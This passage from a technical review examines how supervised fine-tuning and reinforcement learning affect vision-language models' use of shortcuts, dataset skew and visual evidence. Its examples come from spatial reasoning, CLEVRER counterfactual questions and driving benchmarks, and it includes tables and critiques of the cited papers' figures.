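| Medium | 85.5% | 58.7% | 42.5% |
| Hard | 85.3% | 43.3% | 34.9% |

Hard examples improved accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs as much as medium ones did, but lowered it by 14 points on artistic images. They hurt performance much less in a second task, which required the model to draw a box around a described object.

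The researchers next compared whole training methods. The table shows average accuracy on four test sets that differ from the training data, two for each task.

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on all examples | 56.5% | 57.6% |
| GRPO | 58.3% | 59.5% |
| SFT on medium examples | 59.0% | 60.4% |
| SFT on easy and medium examples | 59.4% | 61.1% |

The paper gives the last figure as 62.1%, but the four scores it is based on average 61.1%. With either figure, leaving out the hard examples (13.5% of the ImageNet training images) raised the average more than switching to GRPO did. It was also 3.2 to 4.9 times faster, including the time to sort the examples. GRPO still scored higher on one of the four test sets with both models.

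These results show that selecting data can produce a gain of this size, but they don't show that GRPO's gain comes from selection, because two methods can reach similar scores for different reasons. Lu and colleagues tested changes in image style and description wording, but not in viewpoint.

The rule would probably discard most of the TRANCE questions at the start. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B initially got 3.8% of the training questions right, as it did on the test questions, all eight answers would be wrong for at least 73% of them (0.962⁸ = 0.73). In GRPO, a hard question can become a medium one as the model improves, whereas Lu and colleagues sorted the questions only once. *STAR-R1*'s reward weakens the filter further, because eight wrong answers can still earn different amounts of partial credit. *STAR-R1*'s success on new viewpoints is therefore hard to attribute to ignoring questions that the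 model always gets wrong.

The rule could also backfire on data with a strong shortcut, because a model that follows the shortcut may fail all eight attempts on examples that conflict with it. The rule would then remove the examples that push the model away from the shortcut. Lu and colleagues did not study this case. Whether hard examples should stay in the training set depends on why they are hard, and the rule cannot distinguish a mislabelled photograph from a rare but correctly labelled one.

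### When SFT does as well as RL

In *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) dispute the general claim that RL is better than supervised fine-tuning. They trained four Qwen models on questions from one collection of datasets and tested them on four sets of math questions with images. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | Before | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO |
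|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3% | 33.0% | 31.4% | 34.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1% | 47.7% | 45.7% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5% | 49.6% | 47.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9% | 53.6% | 54.2% | 55.2% |

SFT did better than GRPO for the three weaker models and slightly worse for the strongest. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that a weak model gets most questions wrong in every attempt, which leaves GRPO little to learn from. A first round of SFT produces more right answers for GRPO to use. Tan and colleagues' results on new viewpoints fit this explanation, since a short round of SFT before RL added 30 points for the 2B model but only 2 for the 7B model.

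That suggests Li and colleagues' result depends on the kind of SFT that comes first. They used 9,000 answers without reasoning, which taught the model to skip the comparison, while Tan and colleagues used 1,600 examples with written reasoning. For questions about real scenes, the supplement to the conference version of *STAR-R1* describes a similar combination of SFT on reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, then RL.

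Yu and colleagues also report that SFT with 2,000 examples performed about as well as GRPO with 20,000. However, each SFT example contained more information because it included reasoning written by larger Qwen models, while GRPO used only the final answers to check against. The full training sets had about 50,000 examples for SFT and 30,000 for RL.

RL can also overfit. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on 5,000 or 10,000 examples, the reward kept rising while accuracy on separate mathematical tests first improved and then fell. Running SFT first reduced the problem. On five sets of visual questions that need little reasoning, neither SFT nor RL generalised clearly better, and both left this model slightly worse than before.

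### RL that keeps the shortcut

*ViewFusion* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortcut that can survive RL in models given several pictures of one scene from different viewpoints. Tao, Wang and colleagues report that models trained with ordinary GRPO often start answering before relating the pictures to each other, or rely mostly on one picture. If one picture is enough to answer many of the training questions, this behaviour earns full reward on those questions, much as RL may reward perceptual shortcuts when most questions are easy.

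The evidence for this diagnosis is thin, because the paper gives no figures for the preliminary study behind it. To test their remedy, Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, first with SFT and then with GRPO, to describe how the viewpoints relate before working on the question. On MMSI-Bench, which has 1,000 questions that each involve several images, the original model scored 30.1%, the SFT version 32.4% and the version trained with both 35.4%. A model trained with RL but free to reason in any format scored 33.4%. Each score has a margin of error of about ±3 points, so the 2-point advantage of the fixed format could be chance. A more direct test of whether a model relies on one image would be to remove or swap the others and see whether its answers change.

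*Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) gives a cleaner case of RL and SFT both following the training data, although it concerns rules rather than viewpoints. Its benchmark, VLM-Fix, shows finished boards from four games, including tic-tac-toe, and asks who won or lost. Half of the questions use the standard rule, so three in a row wins at tic-tac-toe, and the other half use the inverse rule, so three in a row loses. Each question states its rule, and both halves use the same boards, so a difference in accuracy between them cannot come from how hard the boards are to read.

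Fourteen VLMs averaged 67.1% accuracy under the standard rule and 52.5% under the inverse rule, where guessing would score 50%. When Alam replaced "winner" and "loser" with meaningless labels, accuracy under the inverse rule rose to 63.1%. When he explained that one label meant a favourable outcome and the other an unfavourable one, accuracy fell to 53.5%. The models seem to associate winning with the usual rule and apply that rule even when the question states another. Reasoning step by step raised accuracy under both rules but left an 11-point gap between them.

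Alam then fine-tuned models on only one of the rules. Both SFT and RL improved accuracy under the trained rule and reduced it under the opposite rule. Training on both rules improved accuracy under both. When the training set contains only the standard rule, no example contradicts the shortcut "the player with three in a row won", whereas a mixed set includes examples that do.

This result helps explain when RL might carry over to new conditions. In *STAR-R1*, the base model could already use a method that worked from every camera, and RL strengthened it. In a game with a fixed rule, the easiest method to write out is to find the row of three and name that player the winner. Reasoning carefully this way would earn full reward in training but give the wrong answer under the inverse rule.

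### What the comparisons hold fixed

The 23-point difference in *STAR-R1* does not isolate the effect of replacing imitation with reward, because several other things changed with the objective. Only the RL model wrote out its reasoning, and GRPO gave more weight to some questions than to others. Both models made two passes through the same pairs, but the RL model generated eight answers per question each time, or about 144,000 in all, so it processed far more text. Longer SFT training would probably not have closed the gap, because the SFT model's accuracy on new viewpoints levelled off after about 1,200 training steps and later fell.

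Tan and colleagues come closer to separating the effect of written reasoning from that of the training objective. Their models wrote out steps after both RL alone and SFT on reasoning, yet on new viewpoints RL was 9 points better than SFT with the 7B model and 9 points worse with the 2B model. Writing out steps therefore cannot explain the whole difference between RL and SFT. But the SFT models learned from other models' reasoning, while the RL models learned from their own, so the two methods differed in the source of the text as well as the objective.

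Lu and colleagues isolate data selection better because they kept the SFT objective and changed only the set of examples. They also kept training at 600 steps, so the models saw each selected example more often than they would have in the full set. Nobody has published the same test with TRANCE's camera pairs.

A fairer test of the objective would be to collect the RL model's correct answers to centre-centre questions, including the written comparisons, and use them for SFT on a fresh copy of the base model. If that copy did as well as the RL model from the left and right cameras, the advantage would come from the training text rather than the reward. Lu and colleagues ran a related experiment on mathematical and general reasoning questions, using the model's own correct answers. Averaged over six benchmarks, the 3B model scored 47.6% after SFT on these answers and 48.1% after GRPO, while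 the 7B model scored 53.2% and 53.1%.

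## When easy perception questions outnumber reasoning questions

A model only needs to describe what it sees to answer many questions that look like tests of reasoning. CLEVRER, a dataset of computer-generated videos in which simple objects slide and collide, includes counterfactual questions about what would have happened without one of the objects. In one video, a purple sphere hits a yellow cylinder, the cylinder hits a green cube, and the cube hits a metal sphere. The question is which of two events would have happened without the cube.

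| Event | In the video | Without the cube |
|---|---|---|
| The cylinder hits the metal sphere | No | Yes |
| The purple sphere hits the metal sphere | No | No |

A model that ignores the missing cube and reports what happened in the video would reject both events, which is right for the purple sphere but wrong for the cylinder. In the video, the cube stands between the cylinder and the metal sphere, so to get the cylinder right, the model would have to work out where it goes once nothing blocks it.

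In another video, a blue sphere hits a red cube, and the cube hits a blue cylinder. The question is what would *not* happen without the rubber object. That object isn't involved in either collision, so removing it wouldn't affect them. The sphere never touches the cylinder in the video, so a description of the video is enough to pick the right answer, "the sphere and the blue cylinder collide."

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts*, call reasoning questions inferential and perception questions observational. They used CLEVRER's collision records to sort the questions automatically, and classed 13,674 of the 18,473 counterfactual training questions (74.0%) as observational. This task skew favours the shortcut of describing the original video.

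The boundary between observational and inferential options is uncertain. According to the supplement to *Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts*, the sorting program labels an option observational if its event appears in the collision record. The purple sphere's collision never happened, so this rule would make it inferential, yet the supplement lists it as an example of an observational option. The natural reading is that an option is easy if judging it from the original video leads to the right answer and hard if doing so leads to the wrong one. On that reading, the easy options are the aligned examples and the hard options are the conflicting ones.

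### What reinforcement learning did to a small model

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 1,000 of these questions using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Accuracy fell from 73.9% to 63.1% on the hard options and stayed level or rose on the easy ones. Because the model was trained with reinforcement learning, the result isn't direct evidence about supervised fine-tuning.

The test had 1,224 hard options, so the fall in accuracy on them has a margin of error of about ±4 points if the options are independent. The fall is therefore too large to be explained by the choice of test questions, though a second training run might have given a different figure. The model probably did not lose ability in general, since that should have lowered accuracy on the easy options too. The results are consistent with the model shifting towards describing the video.

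But the move was far from complete. A model that only described the video would get nearly every hard option wrong, and this one still got 63.1% right. It is hard to tell how much of that is reasoning, because the researchers scored each option separately, although the model had to pick one of about three options per question. If leaving a wrong option unpicked counts as correct, guessing would score about a third on the options that are right answers and about two thirds on the others. The paper does not report how many of the hard options were right answers.

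The reward may explain why a small model would move in this direction. Leaving partial credit aside, a model that reads the video perfectly and always describes it earns the reward on about 74% of the training questions. If a model instead always tries to imagine the scene without the object, and is right 60% of the time, it earns the reward less often. The best policy is to imagine the change only when the removed object matters, but the model must first recognise those cases. Wu and colleagues report that larger models are less prone to the bias, as expected if they imagine the changed scene more accurately.

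The experiment lacks a comparison with the same training on a balanced set, so the 74% is a plausible cause of the fall but not an established one. The skew can also grow during training if a model learns from its own correct answers, because it gets more of the easy questions right.

### How the average hides the loss

The hard options made up 1,224 of the 12,748 in the test, or 9.6%. A fall of 10.8 points on them changes the total by

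0.096 × (−10.8) = −1.04 points.

The model got about 132 more of the hard options wrong. A gain of 1.15 points on the 11,524 easy options would have offset that. Even if the model had lost all its accuracy on the hard options, overall accuracy would have dropped by only about 7 points.

Ordinary GRPO raised the headline accuracy, which counts whole questions instead of options, from 44.7% to 64.9% on CLEVRER's single-answer counterfactual questions. Anyone who looked only at that score would have concluded that training had made the model much better at counterfactual reasoning.

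### Pushing the model away from a biased copy

Wu and colleagues' remedy begins by training a model to use the shortcut. They deleted the condition from easy questions, so that "Which event will happen if the cylinder is removed?" became "Which event will happen?" They then used GRPO to train a copy of the 3B model on 500 of these questions. This produced a *biased model* trained to describe videos, whose parameters stay fixed from then on.

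The main model starts again from the original and trains on 1,000 ordinary counterfactual questions. The new method replaces GRPO's usual penalty for moving too far from the starting version with a bonus for moving away from the biased model. Training maximises

J = (reward term) + β D(π ‖ π_bias),

where π is the main model, π_bias is the biased one and β sets the strength of the push. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

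D(π ‖ π_bias) = Σ π(o) ln [π(o) / π_bias(o)],

summed over the possible outputs o. It is zero when the two models give every output the same probability.

Suppose there are two possible answers, and the biased model assigns 90% to A and 10% to B. If the main model assigns 50% to each, D is 0.51. If it moves to 10% for A and 90% for B, D rises to 1.76. With β = 0.01, the bonus for that move is about 0.012, while the weights that GRPO gives to right and wrong answers are usually around 1. The bonus needs to be this small because on an easy question, the biased model's most likely answer is the right one, and the bonus still rewards moving away from it.

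The table compares this method with several alternatives. MMVU is a set of expert-level questions about videos from various disciplines, and VideoRFT-3B is another group's video-reasoning model.

| Training | CLEVRER | MMVU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 52.8% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 64.9% | 52.0% |
| Pushed away from the starting model | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Pushed away from VideoRFT-3B | 75.4% | 53.1% |
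| Pulled towards the biased model | 74.3% | 52.6% |
| Pushed away from the biased model | 79.1% | 56.8% |

Pushing the model away from the biased one gave the best result on both benchmarks and beat ordinary GRPO on CLEVRER by 14.2 points. But pulling the model towards the biased one also beat ordinary GRPO on CLEVRER, by 9.4 points, so about two thirds of the gain there did not depend on pushing the model away. One possible reason is that ordinary GRPO held the model close to its starting version, which scored only 44.7%. The paper does not include a run without a reference model, which would have tested this. On MMVU, only pushing the model away from the biased one made much difference.

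Accuracy on CLEVRER depended heavily on β, the strength of the push. It was 72.8% with β = 0.001 but 62.2%, below ordinary GRPO, with β = 0.1. Wu and colleagues suggest that a push this strong also removes useful knowledge about collisions. The main text gives β = 0.01 for the final model, but the supplement gives 0.001.

The evidence that the method works elsewhere is mixed. The repelled model beat ordinary GRPO on four other video benchmarks, by 2.0 to 22.1 points. The largest gain was on TempCompass, where the untrained model scored 30.0% and the repelled one 63.5%. Training on a thousand questions about colliding shapes seems unlikely to improve understanding of other videos that much, so part of the gain may come from learning to answer in the expected form. At 7B, the method beat the better of two rival models by 1.2 points on one benchmark and matched the better one on another.

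Wu and colleagues diagnosed the problem by separating hard options from easy ones, but they omit the most relevant result for the repelled model, which is that same split. The model's higher total is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the problem is fixed, because the problem wasn't visible in the total to begin with.

### Supervised training on one form of answer

For SFT, the closest evidence is about question format more than difficulty. In *SPATIALAB*, Wasi, Faisal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,400 spatial questions about cluttered real-world photographs, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on about 560 of them and tested it on the rest. Another language model graded the open-ended answers, and its grades matched those of the majority of human graders 88% of the time. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

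| Category | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| 3D geometry | +7.7 | +3.5 |
| Depth and occlusion | +9.0 | +2.6 |
| Orientation | +13.3 | +2.5 |
| Relative positioning | +1.6 | −0.8 |
| Size and scale | +17.1 | −4.0 |
| Navigation | +16.1 | +2.8 |
| All | +11.0 | +1.1 |

The category with the largest gain on multiple-choice questions had the largest loss on open-ended ones, where the model had to state the answer itself. If the model had become better at judging size, it should have improved on both. Wasi and colleagues conclude that SFT trains models for the test rather than the underlying skill, and they suggest that the model overfitted to the distribution of answers and lost some of its language ability.

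The numbers support a weaker claim, that a clear gain in one format came with no clear gain in the other. The paper describes a sharp drop in open-ended performance, but its own table shows a slight rise. The loss on size and scale is consistent with six fewer correct answers out of 152, which could be chance, as could the overall gain of 1.1 points.

Even the multiple-choice gain is hard to interpret. In this experiment the model scored 25.6% before training, about what guessing would give with four options, and 36.6% afterwards. But in the main evaluation on all 1,400 questions, the same model scored 41.4% without training. Its open-ended score before training was 34.4% in one evaluation and 12.9% in the other. Using different subsets of the questions could not produce gaps this large, so the evaluations must have differed in some other way, such as the prompt or the grading. Part of the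 apparent gain may therefore come from the model learning how to give its answer.

### A few varied questions against many templates

Developers can easily produce many spatial questions by filling in templates such as "Is [A] on the right of [B]?" In *OmniSpatial*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 200,000 template questions and another on 6,900 more varied questions, drawn from sources including web photographs, driving tests and spatial puzzles. They then tested both copies on about 1,500 human-written questions. The table shows results for five of the ten question types.

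| Question type | Before | 6,900 varied | 200,000 template |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the camera's viewpoint | 59.4% | 68.6% | 72.6% |
| From another viewpoint in the scene | 33.3% | 36.8% | 35.1% |
| Handling objects | 55.4% | 59.2% | 50.9% |
| Traffic | 46.1% | 50.1% | 40.9% |
| Geometric reasoning | 23.9% | 31.7% | 24.4% |
| All ten types | 40.3% | 48.1% | 41.6% |

The varied set raised average accuracy by 7.82 points, while the template set, which was 29 times as large, raised it by 1.29. Template training mostly helped with questions from the camera's viewpoint, where it produced the largest gain of all, 13.1 points. It lowered accuracy on five of the ten question types, whereas the varied set improved all ten.

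However, the comparison gives the varied set an advantage because that set resembles the test in its sources and style. Zhang and colleagues built it by dividing one collection into training and test questions, then adding material from other datasets to the training part. The template set copies the construction of VSI-Bench, a benchmark of questions about indoor videos, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how the model trained on it performed on that benchmark.

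A second experiment partly answers this objection. When Zhang and colleagues added their varied questions to another group's training data, accuracy on VSI-Bench, a test from a different source, rose slightly, from 41.7% to 43.7%. Neither experiment changed the share of easy questions while keeping everything else the same, so they show that variety helps but not that task skew itself does harm.

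### Which part of the model changed

When a model gets worse at one kind of question, it may have lost an ability or stopped using one it still has. In *Sophon*, Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026) tried to tell which by looking inside four open VLMs of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their test images show only a set of blue points and a red copy that has been shifted, turned or resized. The model has to say, for example, which way the red points should move to line up with the blue ones.

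The open models did little better than guessing on Sophon. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 88.8% on an existing spatial benchmark but 51.1% on Sophon, where GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%. Yet the open models contained much of the information they needed. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal features, recovered the direction from various image encoders with 83% to 85% accuracy. Probes on the language part, at the point where the model gives its answer, reached 80% to 86%. LLaVA-NeXT could also do the geometry. Its accuracy on the simplest direction questions rose from 41% to 85% when Gazak and colleagues gave it the points' coordinates as text.

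They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 examples with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of SFT that trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. This raised accuracy by 25 to 35 points. To find which layers produced the gain, they repeated the training with the added matrices in only some layers. In three of the models, training all but the last five layers of the language part produced 96% to 102% of the gain from training the whole language part, while training only the last five produced almost none. In Qwen2.5-VL, including the last five layers lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 64.6%.

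Removing parts of a finished update gave the same result. Undoing the changes to the image encoder moved accuracy by at most 1.3 points, while undoing the changes to the earlier language layers returned every model to its starting level. The encoder's features had also barely changed, since probes on them gave nearly the same accuracy as before. Fine-tuning had mostly taught the models to use visual information they already had.

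Training helped much less where the encoder's information was poor. Probes of the encoder were 97% to 100% accurate for shifts and changes of size, but only 57% to 78% for rotation. After training on 1,000 examples about rotation alone, Qwen2.5-VL was still at chance on the direction of rotation, and its accuracy on shifts had fallen from 47% to 30.5%.

A model's answers are similarly uneven on MindCube, a benchmark about scenes photographed from several positions, but the benchmark doesn't show where in the model the unevenness arises. In *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (2025), Wang, Yin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on MindCube's questions and answers.

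| How the camera moved | Share of the benchmark | Before | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the objects | 86% | 36.0% | 52.5% |
| Around the objects | 9% | 45.2% | 67.6% |
| Turning on the spot | 5% | 34.0% | 34.5% |

Overall accuracy on the smaller test set rose from 37.8% to 52.7%, but again one group of questions, those about turning, did not improve. Models can answer questions of this kind, since GPT-5 got 93.3% of the turning questions in the full benchmark right. Rarity may explain part of the lack of improvement, but it cannot explain all of it, because the next rarest kind of question improved the most.

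The same experiments contain a possible shortcut in the training answers. In some runs, the model had to write out a map of the scene before answering. When the training maps always listed objects in a fixed spatial order, such as clockwise, 89.1% of the model's maps had every relation between objects right, compared with 45.5% when the order was random. Accuracy on the questions was almost identical, at 54.4% and 54.3%. The fixed order evidently made the maps easier to write but no more useful for answering the questions.

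### A shortcut or narrow training?

Gazak and colleagues also trained on one coordinate system at a time. Cartesian pictures have a square grid and typical answers like "left" or "up", while polar pictures have a centre and typical answers like "inward" or "outward". The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy, averaged over several types of question.

| Training pictures | Cartesian test | Polar test |
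|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 50.8% |
| Cartesian only | 93.0% | 51.7% |
| Polar only | 77.6% | 67.3% |
| Mixed | 88.0% | 62.0% |

After Cartesian training, accuracy on polar questions that asked for a direction fell from 51% to 26%. The model had begun to answer them with Cartesian words such as "left". This drop is hidden in the average over all polar question types, which seems unchanged.

This is mainly a case of narrow training. When every training picture is Cartesian, the coordinate system cannot act as a shortcut cue, because it never varies and so cannot predict whether the answer is "left" or "right". Training never required the model to distinguish between the two vocabularies, and the model went on to use the one it had learned on pictures where it was useless. In the terms of Yang and colleagues, the polar attribute was missing from the training data rather than spuriously correlated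 with a label. The effect also varied between models, with the same Cartesian training raising scores on polar questions by 8.5 points for LLaVA-OneVision and 13.1 for LLaVA-NeXT.

The fine-tuned models' dependence on colour is closer to a shortcut. In training, the task was always to move the red points to match the blue ones, so a model could learn "find the way from red to blue" instead of working out which set should move. When Gazak and colleagues swapped the colours' roles, accuracy fell by 17 to 26 points in three of the four models. It stayed above chance, so the models had not relied on that rule alone. New colours also lowered accuracy by 11 to 30 points. They do not reverse any direction, so part of the loss must come from unfamiliar appearance.

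CLEVRER gives the stronger evidence of a shortcut because its training set contained both perception and reasoning questions. A model could answer most of them correctly by describing the video. After training, the 3B model got worse only on the questions where that approach gave the wrong answer.

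## Driving data, where skews of viewpoint, task and answer meet

A car mostly drives straight, and most of what affects it is in front of it. Questions about driving footage tend to reflect both facts. DriveLM-nuScenes, a well-known set of such questions, uses recordings from cars with six cameras, which face forward, backward and diagonally to each side. Its questions cover what is in view, how objects are moving, what will happen next and what the car should do. A question about a particular object identifies it by the camera's name and the object's position in that camera's image.

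Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) found in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* that "going straight" is the right answer to about 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's own future movement. They also report that simple answers such as "going ahead" can be over 90% accurate on motion questions in driving benchmarks more broadly.

Fine-tuning on such data rewards a model for learning how common each answer is. Suppose that a question has four possible answers, one of which is right 78.6% of the time while the others share the rest equally. A model that gives each answer a probability of 25% has an average loss of ln 4 = 1.39. A model that has learned only the frequencies has an average loss of

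−0.786 ln 0.786 − 0.214 ln (0.214 / 3) = 0.75.

It has removed almost half of the loss without using a picture.

### Answering from a black picture

Xie and colleagues built DriveBench to find out how much VLMs use the pictures. They took 200 frames from DriveLM's training data, chosen to balance the answers, and tested 12 models on 1,261 questions, first with the original pictures and then with black ones. The table shows some of the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, which include perception questions about how an object is moving, with three options, and behaviour questions about what the car carrying the camera will do, with four.

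| | Perception, original | Perception, black | Behaviour, original | Behaviour, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | – | 69.5% | – |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% | 25.5% | 24.0% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% | 36.5% | 40.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 32.5% | 33.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% | 33.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% | 23.0% | 36.5% |

GPT-4o did as well on the perception questions with the pictures blacked out as with them visible, and far better than the 33% expected from guessing. The behaviour results are less informative because GPT-4o was at chance even with the pictures visible, so blacking them out could hardly lower its score.

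The questions probably helped. Xie and colleagues point out that a model can guess how an object is moving from the camera's name and the object's coordinates in the question, so viewpoint can act as a cue even for a model that is given no image.

The answers also seem to be incompletely balanced. LLaVA-1.5 kept answering "going ahead" whatever was wrong with the picture, and its 13B version scored exactly 50% with and without pictures. If that version always gave the same answer, that answer is correct for half of the three-option questions, and GPT-4o's 59% is only 9 points better than always choosing it. Xie and colleagues also preferred questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, because they took a correct answer as a sign that the frame contained enough evidence. That filter would also favour questions that GPT-4o could guess.

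They also tested a model fine-tuned on DriveLM-nuScenes. GPT-3.5 graded its answers from 0 to 100, including those to open-ended questions. Without pictures, its score fell from 44.3 to 4.7 on predicting what other road users would do, but only from 68.7 to 65.2 on planning. The frames come from the training data, so the model may have seen these questions in training, and memory could account for some of the planning score. Generic driving advice could account for more of it, because models not fine-tuned on DriveLM also did well on planning without pictures. GPT-4o scored 75.8 with pictures and 73.2 without. Xie and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on DriveLM mostly taught the model the expected form of answer. The fine-tuned model clearly led the others on word overlap with the reference answers, but trailed GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B when GPT-3.5 graded the content.

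### Wrong options that give away the right one

Developers often have a language model write the options for multiple-choice questions, which can add another clue to the right answer. Kulgod, Ye and colleagues studied this in *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving* (2026), using ten-second clips of traffic seen from above. The task was to choose the sentence that described what one road user did, such as turning or changing lanes. Gemini 2.5 rewrote each clip's label as a sentence, which became the right option, and made up three wrong ones.

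The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B on these questions, then tested it with the video blanked out. On questions that did not offer "the road user is not visible" as an option, the model scored 91.9%, 66.9 points above guessing. Before fine-tuning, it had scored 1.6 points *below* guessing on the same questions, so a blind test of the original model would have found nothing wrong. Another group of questions included "not visible" as a wrong option. Although that is the sensible choice when the screen is blank, the fine-tuned model still picked the option marked as right 64.7% of the time.

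Kulgod and colleagues then replaced the invented options with right answers from other clips that showed different manoeuvres. Every sentence could now appear as a right or wrong option, so its style was no longer a clue to the answer. After training on the new questions, the model's blind accuracy was only 2.9 points above guessing. Its accuracy with video was 75.7%, compared with 93.8% on the old questions, though the new options may also be harder to tell apart.

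This works because the researchers had made all manoeuvres equally common. Let π_i be the share of clips that show manoeuvre i. If the wrong options are a random selection of the other manoeuvres, the probability that option i is right, given the four on offer, is

π_i / (π_1 + π_2 + π_3 + π_4).

Borrowing options from other clips removes clues in the wording but leaves answer skew in place. If each answer were right for an equal share of the clips, every option would be right 25% of the times it appeared. But if "going straight" were the right answer for 78.6% of the clips, it would be right at least 78.6% of the times it appeared.

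Kulgod and colleagues also tried a training schedule that withholds the options from many examples at first, so that the model has to write the answer itself. The share of examples without options at training step t is

x(t) = max(d_min, d_max − d_min (t/τ)²),

where d_max is the starting share, d_min the lowest share allowed and τ the length of the schedule. With d_max = 0.8 and d_min = 0.2, the share would be 0.75 halfway through and still 0.6 at the end. The researchers may have meant to multiply the square by d_max − d_min, which would bring the share down to 0.2.

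The schedule raised accuracy with video from 75.7% to 77.3%, and from 88.1% to 92.1% when training also updated the image encoder. Kulgod and colleagues attribute this to better use of the video. But blind accuracy also rose, from 2.9 to 5.4 points above guessing in the first case and from 4.5 to 4.9 in the second. The new options had already removed nearly all of the text cue, so the schedule's benefit must have come from something else, such as practice in describing the clips.

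### Auditing a benchmark by training on it

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a routine check for cues that a model can learn from text. The designer divides the test questions into five parts, fine-tunes a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and answers in four of them, and tests it on the fifth. The designer repeats this with each part held out in turn, so every question is scored using a model that never trained on it. The difference between the average score and the same model's score before fine-tuning measures how much of the benchmark a model can learn to answer without visual input.

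The difference was 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench, both of which use question templates. In CV-Bench's depth questions, for instance, books were the closer object in 60 of 64 cases, while a bookcase was closer in none of 42. A model can exploit this pattern without using the height cue that Min and colleagues found in the same benchmark's pictures.

On MMMU, a benchmark that requires a lot of factual knowledge, the difference was −0.7 points, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, probably using information learned in training. An ordinary blind test and this audit therefore detect different problems, and a benchmark can pass one while failing the other.

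The audit also gives each question a score, which helps the designer decide what to rewrite or remove. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates, and its accuracy on the benchmark rose by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 without. They then used hand-written filters to remove the most guessable questions, which made up 54% of the benchmark. The fine-tuned model's score fell from 57.1% to 48.7% with video and from 44.7% to 32.0% without. The gap between the two widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it unchanged on average.

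Brown and colleagues did not audit any driving benchmarks, but their method should suit them. All questions about one drive should stay together when the benchmark is split, because frames from the same drive often share objects and answers. The audit would not catch a model that looks only at the front camera, because that model still uses the images.

### Which camera contains the evidence?

In *Where Does the Answer Come From?*, Wang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested for that problem with 122 questions about possible conflicts between road users in nuScenes, such as a pedestrian crossing or a car cutting in. Later work calls this test GoldenView. Annotators marked the camera with the most direct evidence for each answer and left out questions for which several cameras were equally good. The models saw all six camera images and had to name the right camera or say that none was enough.

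The published percentages imply that 88 of the questions depend on a front view, 26 on a side view and 2 on a rear view, and that no camera is enough for the other 6. The table shows how often each model named the right camera. The overall figures are averages of five runs.

| Model | All questions | Front (88) | Side (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.6% | 96.6% | 46.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 88.6% | 53.8% |
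| Gemini | 74.1% | 87.5% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.6% | 79.5% | 30.8% |
| InternVL3 | 61.5% | 73.9% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.6% | 0.0% | 46.2% |

GoldenView is itself strongly skewed toward front views. If "front" means only the camera that faces straight ahead, always naming that camera would score 72%, more than any of the three open models. Wang and colleagues report that models choose the front camera too often, but do not say how often. The lower accuracy on side views fits this, though an object at the side is also more likely to be split across two pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by contrast, never named the correct camera when the evidence was in front.

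Wang and colleagues also report that in 192 of 732 cases, a model chose the wrong camera but gave the right answer. The answers come from a separate run in which the model received only the correct picture, so the count doesn't show that any model answered correctly while relying on the wrong view.

In a third test, the models had to name the camera and answer the question together. Claude got both right 73.2% of the time, compared with 89.3% for answers alone when it was given the right picture. Its mistakes about the camera would produce almost exactly this drop, since multiplying its 82.6% accuracy at naming the camera by 89.3% gives 73.8%. Detecting answers that don't depend on the evidence would require knowing how often the models answered correctly in this test while naming the wrong camera.

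Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, come closer by withholding cameras. For each of 55 GoldenView questions, they split the six views into two groups of three, only one of which contained the marked camera. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, answered from each group and from all six views. Every model was more accurate with the marked camera, by a median of 27.9 points, so the evidence from that camera did affect their answers.

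But in 59.3% of cases, a model gave the same answer from each camera group alone as from all six views. Since only one group contained the marked evidence, many of these answers must have been based on something else, such as the wording, what usually happens in traffic or a partial view of the same object. The models also underestimated the effect of the missing views. When given only one group, they predicted that the other cameras would change their answer in a median of 1.8% of cases, but the answer changed in 28.7%. Differences between the prompts could account for some of those changes, and the figures are rough because there were only 55 questions.

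### Taking away every camera but the front one

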